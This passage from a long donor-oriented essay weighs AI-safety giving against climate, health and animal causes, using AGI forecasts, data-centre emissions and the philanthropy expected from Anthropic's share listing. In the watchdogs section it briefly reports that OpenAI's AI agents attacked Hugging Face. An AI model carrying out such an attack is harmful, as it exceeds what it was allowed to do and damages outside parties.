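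The results also depend on the exact formula. Duffy used two formulas for aversion to making no difference and reports that they give about the same results. But the table uses the milder one, and the other rates even project 7 as harmful. She also writes that aversion to the worst outcomes raises the relative value of existential-risk work, although it shrinks project 7's lead over bednets from 44-fold to sixfold. At the higher welfare ranges, the hen campaigns do about 40 to 60 times as much good as bednets in every column, but a donor who gives hens almost no weight would reject that result.

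Some of the model's assumptions favour AI safety work. It assumes that every existential-risk project does good in expectation, and that the chance of having an effect is fairly high even in the most cautious cases. Other assumptions favour the alternatives, such as the low risk of harm from health or animal work and the exclusion of everyone who lives more than 180 years from now. All the projects are invented, so we can't tell from the model which column of numbers describes a real AI safety group.

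### The 2026 model

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and uses a much larger model to divide them among eight existing funds. These funds cover global health, lead poisoning, farmed animals, nuclear weapons, AI and biological risks. The researchers estimate each fund's effects in six periods, from the next few years to more than 500 years away, under eight attitudes to risk. They then score the funds under fourteen worldviews, each of which is a set of views on how much animals matter, how much each period counts and how to treat risk.

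Effects in the most distant period can outweigh all the others. Suppose an AI fund averts 100 DALYs per $1,000 in the next century and a million after 500 years. The fund scores 100 under a worldview that ignores the last period, but 1,100 under one that counts even a thousandth of it. Rethink Priorities confirms that funds for preventing catastrophes score very high if that period gets any weight meaningfully above zero. If a fund might raise the risk, someone with a very cautious worldview can reject it because the possible loss is as large as the possible gain.

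When the fund launched, five of the fourteen worldviews, with 30% of the total weight, therefore gave no value to effects more than 100 years away. The estimates for the others largely assumed a time of perils. Duffy conceded to commenters that the future might follow another path, such as constant risk, and that the model needed to allow for this.

The researchers have since changed how the model treats the future. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, each worldview now sets two discounts for each period, one for effects that wash out and another for cluelessness about whether they are good. This makes it easier to tell Tarsney's objection from Greaves's. Some worldviews also give less weight to the most extreme results. One counts the lower 97.5% of simulated results in full and gives higher results progressively less weight. Rethink Priorities admits that a different cut-off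 would have given different results.

According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, beliefs about animals, risk and cluelessness matter at least as much to the final split as the cost-effectiveness of the work. The recommended split gives animal welfare a relatively large share, which one commenter put at 46%. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* expresses less confidence in how the money for catastrophic risks is divided between AI, nuclear and biological risks. The first round distributed more than $700,000, according to Webster in *Cross-Cause Fund*.

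A commenter on the launch objected that many of the researchers had a background in animal welfare and that none, in his view, had a special interest in global health. Marcus Davis, who leads the organisation, replied that the project's leader had started out in global health research, and that people from every cause had accused the group of bias. Publishing the assumptions lets others check them but doesn't make them right. The group still promises, in its FAQ, a detailed analysis of how much the results change with the inputs. Until that appears, a donor should treat the recommended split as one group's judgement.

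### Where climate falls

The model doesn't yet include climate funds, but the figures in earlier sections allow a rough comparison. Suppose climate change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, as Ord estimates, and this risk grows in proportion to the next 2,000 billion tonnes of emissions. A climate group that averts a tonne for $1 would then lower the risk by about 1 in 2 million for every $1 billion spent. If all future people count and later risk falls to 0.1% per century, that reduction is 40 times the bar set by malaria work. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure for AI, 1 in 100,000, is 20 times the climate figure.

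A longtermist who accepts these numbers should therefore rank AI first, climate advocacy second and bednets third. The second place is fragile because, counting only its effect on extinction, climate advocacy falls below the bar at Halstead's upper figure of 1 in 100,000 for direct extinction from warming, or at $100 a tonne. If risk stays at 20% per century, climate advocacy reaches only about a fifth of the bar even with Ord's estimate, before counting the deaths that ordinary warming causes.

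| Moral view or attitude | AGI-risk work | Present charity | Climate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | Leads if $1 billion removes more than about 0.0024–0.0037 points of risk | Leads otherwise | Weak, since most benefits come later |
| All future people count, and risk soon falls for good | Leads by a wide margin | Usually last | Second on Ord's estimate at $1 a tonne |
| All future people count, but risk stays at 20% per century | Leads above about 0.00025 points per $1 billion | Leads otherwise | Close to or behind health |
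| Creating people is no benefit, but those who will exist anyway count | Loses most of the extra value of preventing extinction, keeps that of preventing tyranny | Strong | Keeps most of its value |
| Averse to making no difference or doing harm | Only reliable projects compete | Favoured | Uncertain policy campaigns lose ground |
| Averse to the worst outcomes | Reliable projects stay ahead of bednets | Stays competitive | Useful as insurance against extreme warming |
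| Clueless about effects after about a century | Leads above roughly 0.002 points per $1 billion | Strong | Loses the value of preventing later damage |
| Animals count for a great deal | Competes with animal charities | Animal charities beat bednets | Depends on its effects on animals, which these models omit |

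## How advanced AI changes the value of other causes

The estimates so far treat each cause as independent of the others, but the causes affect each other in ways that can change their ranking. Bednets would no longer be needed if AI eliminated malaria, and the people they had saved would die early if AI killed everyone. Data centres add to the emissions that climate groups try to cut, and governments at war might take less care with AI.

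### Benefits that arrive after AGI

Suppose there is a 3% chance each year of a change so large that a gift's remaining benefits are either no longer needed or never arrive. A benefit due in t years then keeps 0.97ᵗ of its value. One due in 18 months keeps about 96%, and one due in 40 years keeps about 30%.

Some analysts already make this kind of allowance. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes too much for past trends to be a guide. AGI accounts for 1.6 percentage points of that 2%, and other economic upheavals and extinction account for the rest. He notes that GiveWell allows 1.4% a year for events that would prevent the expected benefits.

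Bednets would keep most of their value if AGI arrived soon, because they wear out in about three years and any deaths they prevent are prevented within that time. A contributor to *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas* who works for the Against Malaria Foundation says the date of AGI makes no difference to the daily work. The only benefit that lies decades ahead is the money that surviving children will earn. That income is 21% of the main benefits in the Ituri estimate, and losing all of it would lower the value of the nets from 16 times GiveWell's cash benchmark to about 13 times. SoGive's Sanjay Joshi tested a similar change by raising GiveWell's discount rate from 4% to 5%. The value of the Against Malaria Foundation's work fell by 4.8%, but that of deworming charities fell by 17 to 19%, because most of their estimated benefit comes from what treated children earn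 as adults.

The value of cutting emissions depends far more on whether such a change happens. In Bressler's model, most of the deaths from a tonne of CO2 come after 2070. If the change has a 3% chance of happening each year, and we count only the deaths that would come before it, about a fifth of the total remains. At $1 a tonne, the cost per death averted in his hotter scenario then rises from $4,400 to about $22,000. The benefits of clean-energy research come even later. If a new technology needs ten years to become cheap and spread, only about 15% of the value remains. Cleaner air is an exception, because people near a coal plant benefit as soon as it closes.

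The same reasoning applies to climate science. *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* points out that dangers from AI may arrive before many effects of warming and asks whether researchers should give more weight to near-term questions.

### How soon AGI may come

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is at the early end of the range of AGI forecasts. In its *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, AI overtakes the best human researchers before the end of 2027, although the group members' median dates were later. A doner who leans towards this view might think there is an even chance of AGI by 2030. The median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 2032 in April 2026, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), down from 2062 in 2020.

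The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI to take longer. In the spring of 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected it around 2050 if it came at all. That implies very roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. The institute requires an AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* describes a test in which the system must pass for human in a two-hour interrogation and assemble a model car.

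The table turns each forecast into a constant yearly chance, starting in 2026, and assumes that AGI cancels every benefit still to come.

| Forecast | Yearly chance | Value kept after 18 months | After 10 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance by 2030 | 16% | 77% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Even chance by 2032 (Metaculus) | 11% | 84% | 31% | 1% |
| The 3% example | 3% | 96% | 74% | 30% |
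| 40% chance by 2050 (the institute's panel) | 2.1% | 97% | 81% | 43% |

The choice of forecast has little effect on the value of bednets, but a benefit 40 years away keeps over 40 times as much value on the panel's forecast as on Metaculus's. The early forecasts also make bednets look less valuable than they should, because someone who expects AGI in 2032 probably doesn't see an 11% chance of it within the next twelve months.

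Most AGI-risk work also has to produce results before AGI arrives. A fellowship that produces a trained researcher in five years keeps 86% of its value if that value falls by 3% a year, but only 56% under the Metaculus forecast. A donor who expects AGI soon therefore has reason to prefer projects that produce results quickly in every cause, including AI safety.

### Whether AGI would cancel the benefits

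The table's strongest assumption is that benefits lose all their value once AGI arrives. If AGI instead has a 50% chance of cancelling a benefit, a benefit 40 years away keeps 50% of its value rather than 1% on the Metaculus forecast, and 71% rather than 43% on the panel's forecast. The value of work on a problem can therefore depend more on how AGI affects that problem than on when AGI arrives.

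*Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, from Rethink Priorities, argues that people are too quick to dismiss other causes. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, there is a 90% chance that work on health and animals will still have mattered. Nuclear war would also have made most other work pointless, yet few people concluded that nothing else was worth doing. In 1951, Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century human life would have ended, humanity would have returned to barbarism or a single government would rule the world, but none of these happened.

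A commenter proposed a milder claim, that AI removes 50 to 90% of the value of other work. The team agreed that AI could take "chunks" out of the value of many projects, but refused to apply one rule to all of them because AI could also make some problems worse, which would make work on them more valuable. In its main example, factory farming, AI might lead to cheap meat grown from cells, or it might make cages more profitable. Another commenter correctly pointed out that work on AI could still be more valuable than projects that keep all their value. The team says it didn't try to answer that question, and its essay shows only that donors still need to compare AI work with other causes.

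AGI might even raise the value of saving a child. ScienceMon (2025), a pseudonymous biologist, argues in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* that if superintelligence goes badly, they won't be alive to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes well, nobody will need their help much. Both outcomes favour giving to global health now. Suppose a child saved today would normally live another 63 years. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years' time lowers the expected figure to about 58. But if there is also a 30% chance that AI doubles the value of the child's life through better health or wealth, the expected value rises to the equivalent of about 77 years.

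That doesn't put malaria ahead of AI safety, because the same gains would make everyone's life more valuable, and a catastrophe would destroy all of that value. But it does weaken the idea that a donor should let children die now because AI will soon cure malaria, since those children would die before the cure arrived.

### Leaving disease and the climate to AI

Many people with money or influence expect AI to do much of the work of other causes. The World Economic Forum's *What is AI's role in the climate transition* (2025) describes AI as a "unique opportunity to manage the climate crisis", but also calls for governments to limit AI's energy use and steer investment towards socially useful applications. The Gates Foundation and Anthropic have committed $200 million to programmes that use Anthropic's Claude models to screen vaccine candidates and support health workers and farmers, mostly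 in poorer countries, according to Observer. The "effective accelerationists" whom O'Neill and colleagues describe go further and want AI development to be as fast and unconstrained as possible.

Some of this optimism is reasonable. AI is good at searching huge numbers of possible molecules or materials, and no one is using it to make malaria harder to fight. For energy, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035. That assumes companies and governments overcome barriers such as the shortage of skilled staff that energy companies report. The IEA also estimates that economic growth driven by AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4% by the same year, which could use up the whole saving.

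O'Neill and colleagues report that over 80% of studies describe AI's effect on the environment as positive, but most cover a single application. When a factory becomes more efficient, its owners often make more instead of using less. If AI caused explosive growth, the extra production could outweigh any improvement in efficiency. Much would depend on whether the growth ran on clean energy, and the IEA thinks energy policy and technology will affect demand far more than AI-driven growth does.

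Poor people often die of diseases that we already know how to prevent or treat. A bednet costs about $6, and children still die because they don't have one. The Rethink Priorities team makes a similar point about HIV, where excellent treatments exist but American politicians cut the money and staff that delivered them. It cites an estimate that the cuts could lead to 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. Companies also have too little reason to invent things for people who can't pay. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that the capacity to make Covid-19 vaccines was worth an estimated $5,800 per course to the world, while buyers paid $6 to $40. An AI that makes research cheaper would help with this lack of incentive, but someone would still have to buy and deliver the results.

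If AI could solve these problems, delaying it would lead to more deaths. McAleese (2022) considers this tradeoff for existential risks in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He thinks a safe superintelligence could remove most of these risks, but guesses that each extra year of safety research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point. By Ord's estimate, climate change adds only about 0.001 percentage points of existential risk a year, so that risk is almost no reason to hurry AI development.

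Disease gives a better argument against delaying AGI. If AGI would immediately end the roughly 10 million deaths a year from cheaply preventable illness, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points to save lives overall, counting only people alive today. McAleese's guess is that a year of research would lower the risk by about eight times that much. If it achieved only a hundredth of what he expects, more people would die because of the delay than it saved. But AGI would hardly end those deaths immediately, since they continue even though people already know how to prevent them.

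### The electricity that AI uses

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and consumption by those built for AI grew by 50%. The IEA projected that the total would reach 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, then raised this to about 1,000 TWh in its *World Energy Outlook 2026*. Kitson (2026) reports that CO₂ emissions from data centres are expected to rise by 70% by 2030. AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase in electricity use (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026).

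The fuel used to power data centres varies by region. The IEA expects that in 2030 coal will supply about half the electricity for China's AI data centres, gas about 60% in the United States, and renewables nearly 70% of data-centre power in the European Union (Mint, *US, China lead AI expansion*). Demand from data centres can also keep old plants open. The Trump administration has pushed to delay the closure of American coal plants because of this demand (Semafor, *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds*, 2026).

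These emissions do real harm but are a small part of the climate problem. In its earlier report, the IEA expected them to double to about 350 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035, around 2% of the electricity sector's total. That implies roughly 175 million tonnes a year now. On Bressler's two estimates, a year of emissions at the current level would cause about 19,000 to 39,000 deaths by 2100. One person's chatbot use adds very little. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 1% of the electricity data centres use today, although generating video or running AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request.

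AI's electricity use affects the climate, and Felippa Amanta and Charlie Wilson of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute warn that AI could also raise emissions by changing how people behave. Nobody can yet measure this effect as accurately as electricity use.

### Whether limits on data centres would slow dangerous AI

Some people hope to deal with both problems by restricting data centres. O'Neill and colleagues argue that environmental damage and AI risk both come from the pursuit of endless economic growth. They propose capping resource use and favouring AI tools over agents that act on their own. Physical limits can also slow the industry. The IEA says planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and it has already lowered its forecast because of shortages of memory chips and power equipment.

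But an environmental limit may not reduce the risk from AI. A model trained using wind power is as dangerous as the same model trained using coal power, so a carbon cap would mostly change which fuel developers use. A ban on data centers in one county moves them to another. When American developers couldn't get grid connections quickly, some planned their own gas plants, which may have increased emissions.

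A worldwide cap on AI's electricity would do more, though less than it seems. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. At a tenfold rate, companies could run ten times as many of the same tasks after a year on the same electricity. Without a cap, if their electricity use grew by 50%, as it did for AI data centres in 2025, they could run 15 times as many. A company short of power could also cut services to customers before it cut the training of its most powerful models. A limit on the computation used for training would address the danger more directly.

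The climate researchers Bauer and Wagner think governments should guide both the AI build-out and the move to clean energy, since they consider both almost inevitable. That may be good climate policy, but running AI on clean power doesn't make it safer.

Climate policy can also speed up AI. Founders Pledge wants faster permits for energy projects, which would help relieve one of the shortages holding back data centres. Suppose a $10 million permit campaign averts 10 million tonnes of CO2, or about 1,100 to 2,300 deaths. The institute forecasts that rapid AI progress would add eight percentage points of catastrophic risk. On that forecast, the campaign would lose all its benefit if it made rapid progress more likely by 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30,000. Nobody could detect such a small effect, and the forecast may overstate how much risk speed alone adds. A donor who gives great weight to AI risk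 should still prefer climate projects that don't supply power to data centres, such as replacing coal where no data centres are planned.

### Whether climate work or aid makes AI safer

Work on other causes might reduce the risk from AI by making the world calmer and better governed. McAleese lists war among the things that could raise AI risk. A government that fears defeat may use an AI system before anyone has tested it properly. The Rethink Priorities team suggests, "more speculatively", that a better climate or easier access to resources could reduce tensions between countries when they need to cooperate on AI.

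The effect of emissions on AI risk looks small even on generous assumptions. Suppose another 2,000 billion tonnes of CO2 would raise the chance of a great-power war before AGI by five percentage points, and such a war would raise the risk of extinction from AI from 5% to 10%. The emissions would then add 0.25 percentage points to the risk. A climate programme that spends $1 billion at $1 a tonne avoids one part in 2,000 of those emissions, so it lowers the AI risk by about 0.0001 percentage points. That is roughly a twentieth of the reduction $1 billion would have to achieve to match malaria charities.

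The real figure is probably lower because of timing. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, a tonne of emissions avoided today will have changed the temperature very little by then. Help with current droughts and floods could matter sooner, but a donor would need evidence that it changes how the countries building AI treat one another. The case for poverty relief as a way to reduce the risk from AI is weaker still. A child in Ituri deserves the donor's full concern, but saving her will hardly affect the rivalry between the United States and China. Diplomacy between the countries building AI would address the danger much more directly.

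A better argument for climate work is that it serves as insurance. *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* covers the cases where AGI comes late, governments hold it back, or it changes little. The heat deaths in Bressler's model would still occur in those cases. The yearly chance in the table already accounts for them, so climate work keeps some of its value even under the earliest AGI forecasts.

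### Actions with two aims

A project that serves two causes has to do more good than the best project for either one alone. Suppose a donor's $8,000 would save four lives in expectation through a good AI safety group, or two through a malaria charity. A project that did as much for health as the malaria charity would also have to do more than half as much for AI safety as the AI group. If the AI group would save 20 lives, the project would have to do more than 90% as much. Projects with two aims are therefore most likely to be the best choice when a donor thinks the causes are nearly equal.

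Campaigns against data centres probably fail this test. They avert fewer emissions per dollar than the best clean-energy advocacy if the companies build elsewhere, and they affect AI risk less directly than rules on training. The programmes that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation support may do a lot for health, but screening vaccines doesn't make AI safer, so a donor should judge these programmes as health projects.

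Large funders have another option, which the Center for Global Development recommends to the new AI philanthropists. They can make a legally binding promise to pay for a breakthrough, such as a vaccine for a disease that mainly affects poor people, only if someone achieves it. This would direct AI towards problems that the market neglects without requiring funders to bet that AI will solve them, but it needs far more money than the donor has.

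Protection against pandemics is the most promising case. A system that detects a new virus early helps whether the virus came from an animal, a laboratory accident or a terrorist with an AI adviser. Rethink Priorities adds that controls on the ingredients for biological weapons become more valuable if AI gives more people the knowledge to use them. Stopping an outbreak achieves both aims, so they don't compete for the project's effort. The donor would still need an estimate of how much her $8,000 reduces the chance of an outbreak, and could reject any group that offers a second benefit instead of that estimate.

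## Who else is paying, and when to give

The good that the donor's $8,000 does depends partly on how much other people give to the same cause, and for some causes that amount may soon change. The AI company Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its founders and many of its employees have promised much of their new wealth to charity, and a good part of that money may go to AI safety and global health.

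### What each cause receives now

Totals for different causes count different kinds of money. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025*, a report by the research group Climate Policy Initiative, puts all climate finance in 2023 at $1.9 trillion. Most of that is investment rather than charity, and the total includes households' purchases of electric cars and loans for solar farms. The ClimateWorks Foundation estimates that donors gave between $9.3 billion and $15.8 billion to cut emissions that year.

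Global health funding is usually measured by aid to poorer countries, which includes grants and cheap loans from governments and money from foundations, but not what those countries spend themselves. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimates that this aid fell from $49.6 billion in 2024 to $39.1 billion in 2025. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, according to KSL. Even if it paid all of that in one year, the money would make up for only about a tenth of the 2025 fall.

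Campaigns for farmed animals receive roughly $200 million to $300 million a year worldwide. Spending on AGI risk is harder to total, but head counts give a rough range. 80,000 Hours counts 1,000 people working on alignment and control, and its upper limit for all work on AI risks is 10,000 people. At $150,000 a person, the first group would cost $150 million a year and the second $1.5 billion. These figures exclude computing power and probably include salaries that AI companies pay.

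### Diminishing returns

If returns are logarithmic, as 80,000 Hours expects, the good that a field does is V = k × ln F, where F is its yearly funding and k is a constant for that field. The next dollar then adds k/F, so if funding grows tenfold, the next dollar does a tenth as much good. The last column below uses this rule to show how much good the next dollar would do, compared with today, if a field received another $1 billion a year.

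| Field | Yearly funding | Value of the next dollar after another $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-risk work | $0.15–1.5 billion | 13–60% |
| Farmed animal campaigns | $0.2–0.3 billion | 17–23% |
| Climate philanthropy | $9.3–15.8 billion | 90–94% |
| Health aid | $39 billion | 98% |
| All climate finance | $1,900 billion | Almost 100% |

The same gift would therefore greatly change the two small fields and hardly affect the others. The column can't be used to rank the fields, because k differs between them. The rule is also only an approximation. A new field may need a few well-staffed groups before any of them achieves much, in which case early money can make later money more useful.

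### The money from AI companies

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and trading began on 19 November. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) separates the charitable money into parts that are often added together. Anthropic has contributed 846.8 million of its own shares to the Public Benefit Fund, a company it owns outright. Employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic matches each pledged share with three more for longer-serving staff and one more for newer staff. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares.

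Anthropic's share price has moved a lot since. It closed below $83 for the first time on 24 November (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*), fell as low as $73.85 the next day (CNA, *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*) and closed at $121.04 on 3 December (UA.News, *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*). The table scales the published estimates to the offer price and to the 3 December close.

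| Source of money | Value at $83 | Value at $121.04 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $102 billion | Fund holds the shares; no timetable for giving |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | $29 billion | Most employees can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching | $46 billion | $68 billion | Depends on employees keeping their pledges |
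| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | $163 billion | Founders can withdraw them; some shares locked until late 2027 |

The first three rows total about $199 billion at the December price and about $121 billion at the low eight days earlier. The figures for employees' pledges and matching are based on an estimate by the news site TechCrunch. Anthropic's stock-market filing gives the estimate some support, because it reserves more than 550 million shares for matching, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. In the same filing, Anthropic describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

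Anthropic's board may also add 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline, but Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) leaves each addition to the board's discretion. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is $83 a share, so the first addition could come at $124.50 a share, when 2% of the company would be worth about $42 billion.

Very little of this has reached anyone so far. Canelakes lists about $400 million in other commitments by the company: $200 million for AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for fellowships at non-profits and $50 million for groups in the San Francisco area. Of that $50 million, $500,000 has gone to three local charities and a firefighters' toy programme. Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but that is political spending rather than charity.

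The non-profit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values that stake at about $130 billion, while The Economist values it at about $260 billion. These estimates imply that OpenAI is worth about $500 billion and $1 trillion, respectively. In October 2025, the foundation committed $25 billion to medical research and protection against AI's dangers, but did not say when it would spend the money.

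Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies list their shares. OpenAI has yet to list. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that Berger presents this as a model's projection, not a commitment, and that The Next Web, which published the article, has not verified it. $40 billion a year would be only 6 to 8% of all the sums above, a plausible rate of spending if the shares hold their value and the donors keep their word. It would also slightly exceed all the health aid poorer countries received in 2025.

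### What it could do to the price of a life

Berger told The Economist that the cost of saving a child's life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 as the new money arrives. Under the logarithmic rule, the cost rises in proportion to funding. GiveWell directed $427 million in 2025. If that is the relevant pool, another $850 million a year, about 2% of the giving Berger expects, would triple the cost. If the pool is all health aid, tripling the cost would take another $78 billion a year. His forecast therefore makes sense if donors crowd into the few programmes that GiveWell considers best.

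Donors can switch from health charities to cash payments, which limits how far the value of their donations can fall. The Ituri bednets save a life for $3,700 and do four to five times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly's cash. If their cost rose to about $15,000 to $18,000 a life, they would do no more good than cash. GiveDirectly could absorb billions of dollars, since paying $1,000 to each of a million households would take $1 billion.

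If saving a life through health charities becomes more expensive, AGI-risk work has to achieve less to match them. At $15,000 per life, $1 billion spent on malaria saves about 67,000 people. To match that, $1 billion spent on AI safety has to lower the risk of extinction by only 0.0008 percentage points, instead of the 0.0024 needed at $5,000 per life. But AI safety funding may grow much faster than health funding. If it grows tenfold while health funding triples, the next dollar for AI safety does a tenth as much good as it does now, and the next dollar for health does a third as much. An AI safety project that now does ten times as much good per dollar as bednets would then do only three times as much.

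### Too few people and projects

If a tenth of the $40 billion went to AI safety, that $4 billion a year would pay for about 27,000 people at $150,000 each. The field now has fewer than 10,000. Many of the new people would need years of training, and groups that can't find them may instead pay existing researchers more for the same work.

Giving money away well also takes people. If one grantmaker can properly examine $20 million of grants a year, giving away $4 billion in a year would take 200 of them. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Some charities are preparing for more money, including GiveDirectly, which has secured investment this year to supply many more of the mobile phones, at about $15 each, that poor households need to receive its payments.

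This shortage makes skilled time more valuable relative to money. If the donor could become a grantmaker, or run the finances of a growing research group, a career change might do more for AI safety than her $8,000. Her two hours a week would help only a group that can use someone for so little time.

### If AI shares crash

A fall in AI shares would hurt safety groups more than most charities, because many of their donors hold wealth in those shares. Stan describes independent scrutiny of the leading companies as "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Suppose a research group gets 60% of its $10 million budget from people with AI shares. If the shares fall by 70% and those people cut their gifts in proportion, the group loses $4.2 million and has to dismiss much of its staff.

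Insiders selling their shares could push the price down. PitchBook, a financial data company, expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast for Anthropic, as holders become free to sell in stages, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). That is also when employees will be able to give.

Something similar happened to effective altruist groups in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Groups that had counted on grants from its Future Fund lost them, and some had to return money they had already received. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project to detect new pathogens, says that no court would take the money back this time, because the employees earned their shares legitimately. He is probably right, but a group that hires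 staff before a pledge is paid can still run out of cash.

Even if the price fell 90% from its December level, the fund, the employees' pledges and the matching would be worth a combined $20 billion or so, many times what AI safety groups spend in a year. A crash would therefore do the most damage to groups that had expanded before the money came. It might also slow AI development, which would give researchers more time, though they would have less money.

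### Watchdogs that depend on the companies

Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026. The policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. But according to Transformer, Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A non-profit that owns no Anthropic shares could meet the requirement and still know that a damaging report would hurt its donors.

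Coefficient Giving has a similar problem. It gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's founders, was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. He and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit last year so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, but the non-profit still has more money to spend if Anthropic's share price rises.

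This funding can make the field dependent on the AI companies even when the donors have good motives. If insiders mostly fund research they find sensible, groups that support the companies' plans will grow and groups that oppose them will stay small. Over time, the field could come to agree with the companies without being asked to. Defenders of the funding point out that a gift of shares is final, so the giver no longer gains when those shares rise. They add that many employees joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and may want its tests to be strict. Both points are fair, but they address only the donors' motives.

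That process may already be under way. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, expects little of the money to reach the campaign group PauseAI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which both want a halt to the most advanced AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal alone wouldn't show that motive, since a funder may also turn down a campaign it thinks is ineffective.

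A reviewer can reduce the problem by publishing how much of its income comes from each company's staff, limiting that share, and taking several years' money in advance. Small donors with no stake in AI also help, regardless of diminishing returns, because a group that gets half its budget from them can survive offending the donors who provide the other half.

### A few rich people setting public priorities

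The political philosopher Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is an unelected form of power that taxpayers subsidize. When a donor deducts a gift at a 35% tax rate, the public covers 35 cents of every dollar, whether or not it supports the cause. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that before Anthropic's listing, an open letter called on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good".

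The dispute has also reached party politics. Olson describes how Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, publicised a 2010 blog post by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. In it, Amodei called an adult's death perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. GiveWell's experience supports the critics. Its staff made a milder version of the same judgement until 2019, when the survey in Ghana and Kenya found that the people the money was meant to help disagreed.

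It is less clear what should replace the donors' judgement. Elected governments made the 2025 cuts to health aid, and the children who lost their bednets had no vote. If the founders gave nothing, they would keep their shares and be no less powerful. The objection supports taxing large fortunes, or letting recipients decide, better than it supports refusing the gifts. Reich himself defends foundations that run long experiments governments and companies avoid, and some AI safety research fits that description.

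Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, recommended that Anthropic give its shares directly to the public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. At the December price, the fund could make a one-time payment of $300 to each of about 340 million Americans, or $1,000 to each of 100 million poor households abroad. Giving to the public would still require someone to choose between these groups, and Anthropic has not yet said who will make such choices for the fund.

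### Give now, wait or fill the gaps

Kaufman argues for giving early because a dollar does more good before a large influx of money than after it. The donor can test this for malaria with Berger's prices. Her $8,000 saves 1.6 lives at $5,000 each. If she instead invests it for five years at 4% above inflation, she will have about $9,700, which saves 1.9 lives if the price hasn't changed but only 0.65 if it has tripled. Giving now is better if she thinks the chance of a tripling is above about 27%. A tripling would still be good news, because it would mean that other donors had already paid for the cheapest ways of saving children.

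The choice between giving now and waiting is closer for AI safety, because its funding could fall as well as rise. Suppose that over the next two years there is a 50% chance that funding quadruples, a 30% chance that it stays the same and a 20% chance that it halves. A dollar given then would be worth 0.25, 1 or 2 times as much as a dollar given today, or 0.825 on average. Two years' interest at 4% would raise that to 0.89, so giving now would be better. If the chance of funding halving were 30% and the chance of no change 20%, the two options would be equally good.

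Waiting would also let her see which groups the new donors had funded, and her choice would need to be only about 12% better to make up the difference. But she might spend the savings on something else, or AGI might arrive before she gives. On the Metaculus forecast used earlier, waiting two years would reduce the value of her donation by another fifth. If she waits, she should keep the money out of technology shares, because they would be worth least when safety groups most need donations.

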